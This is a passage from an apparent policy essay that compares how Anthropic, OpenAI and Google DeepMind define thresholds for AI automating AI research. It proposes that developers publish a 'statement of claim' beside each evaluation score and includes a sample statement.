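| Anthropic (July 2026) | Progress doubles, and AI is plausibly a substantial cause | Models could substitute for all research scientists and engineers | How large AI's share must be, and whether replacement requires new methods |
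| OpenAI (April 2025) | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a good assistant, or a new generation takes a fifth of the time | A superhuman research agent | Whether the assistant's help may consist entirely of known methods |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Progress becomes substantially faster than in the past | A model could automate any team that improves AI | How much faster is "substantially", and whether replacement requires new methods |

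Developers could fill most of these gaps with a short statement beside each score. It should name the target work, the role of published methods, the starting baseline, the kind of recall that the testers exclude, and the decision that the score will inform. For a test like Anthropic's harder training-speed task, a model statement of claim might read:

> This score is evidence of how much the model would speed up our engineers' work on our own training code over the next six months. We give the model credit for using published methods because our engineers can use them too. The starting code already contains every published optimisation that our training code uses, listed below. We exclude runs in which the model reproduced a known solution to this task, and we describe how we looked for them. We will use the score to decide whether to measure the model's effect on real projects before giving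 it to all research staff. We do not offer the score as evidence that the model can discover new methods.

A statement for the replacement condition would instead define the target work as everything the company's researchers do, including the search for new methods. It would still allow published methods as tools, but it would also require some tasks that no published method solves, with a separate score for them. The testers would exclude any recalled answers to those tasks and report how they searched for earlier work.
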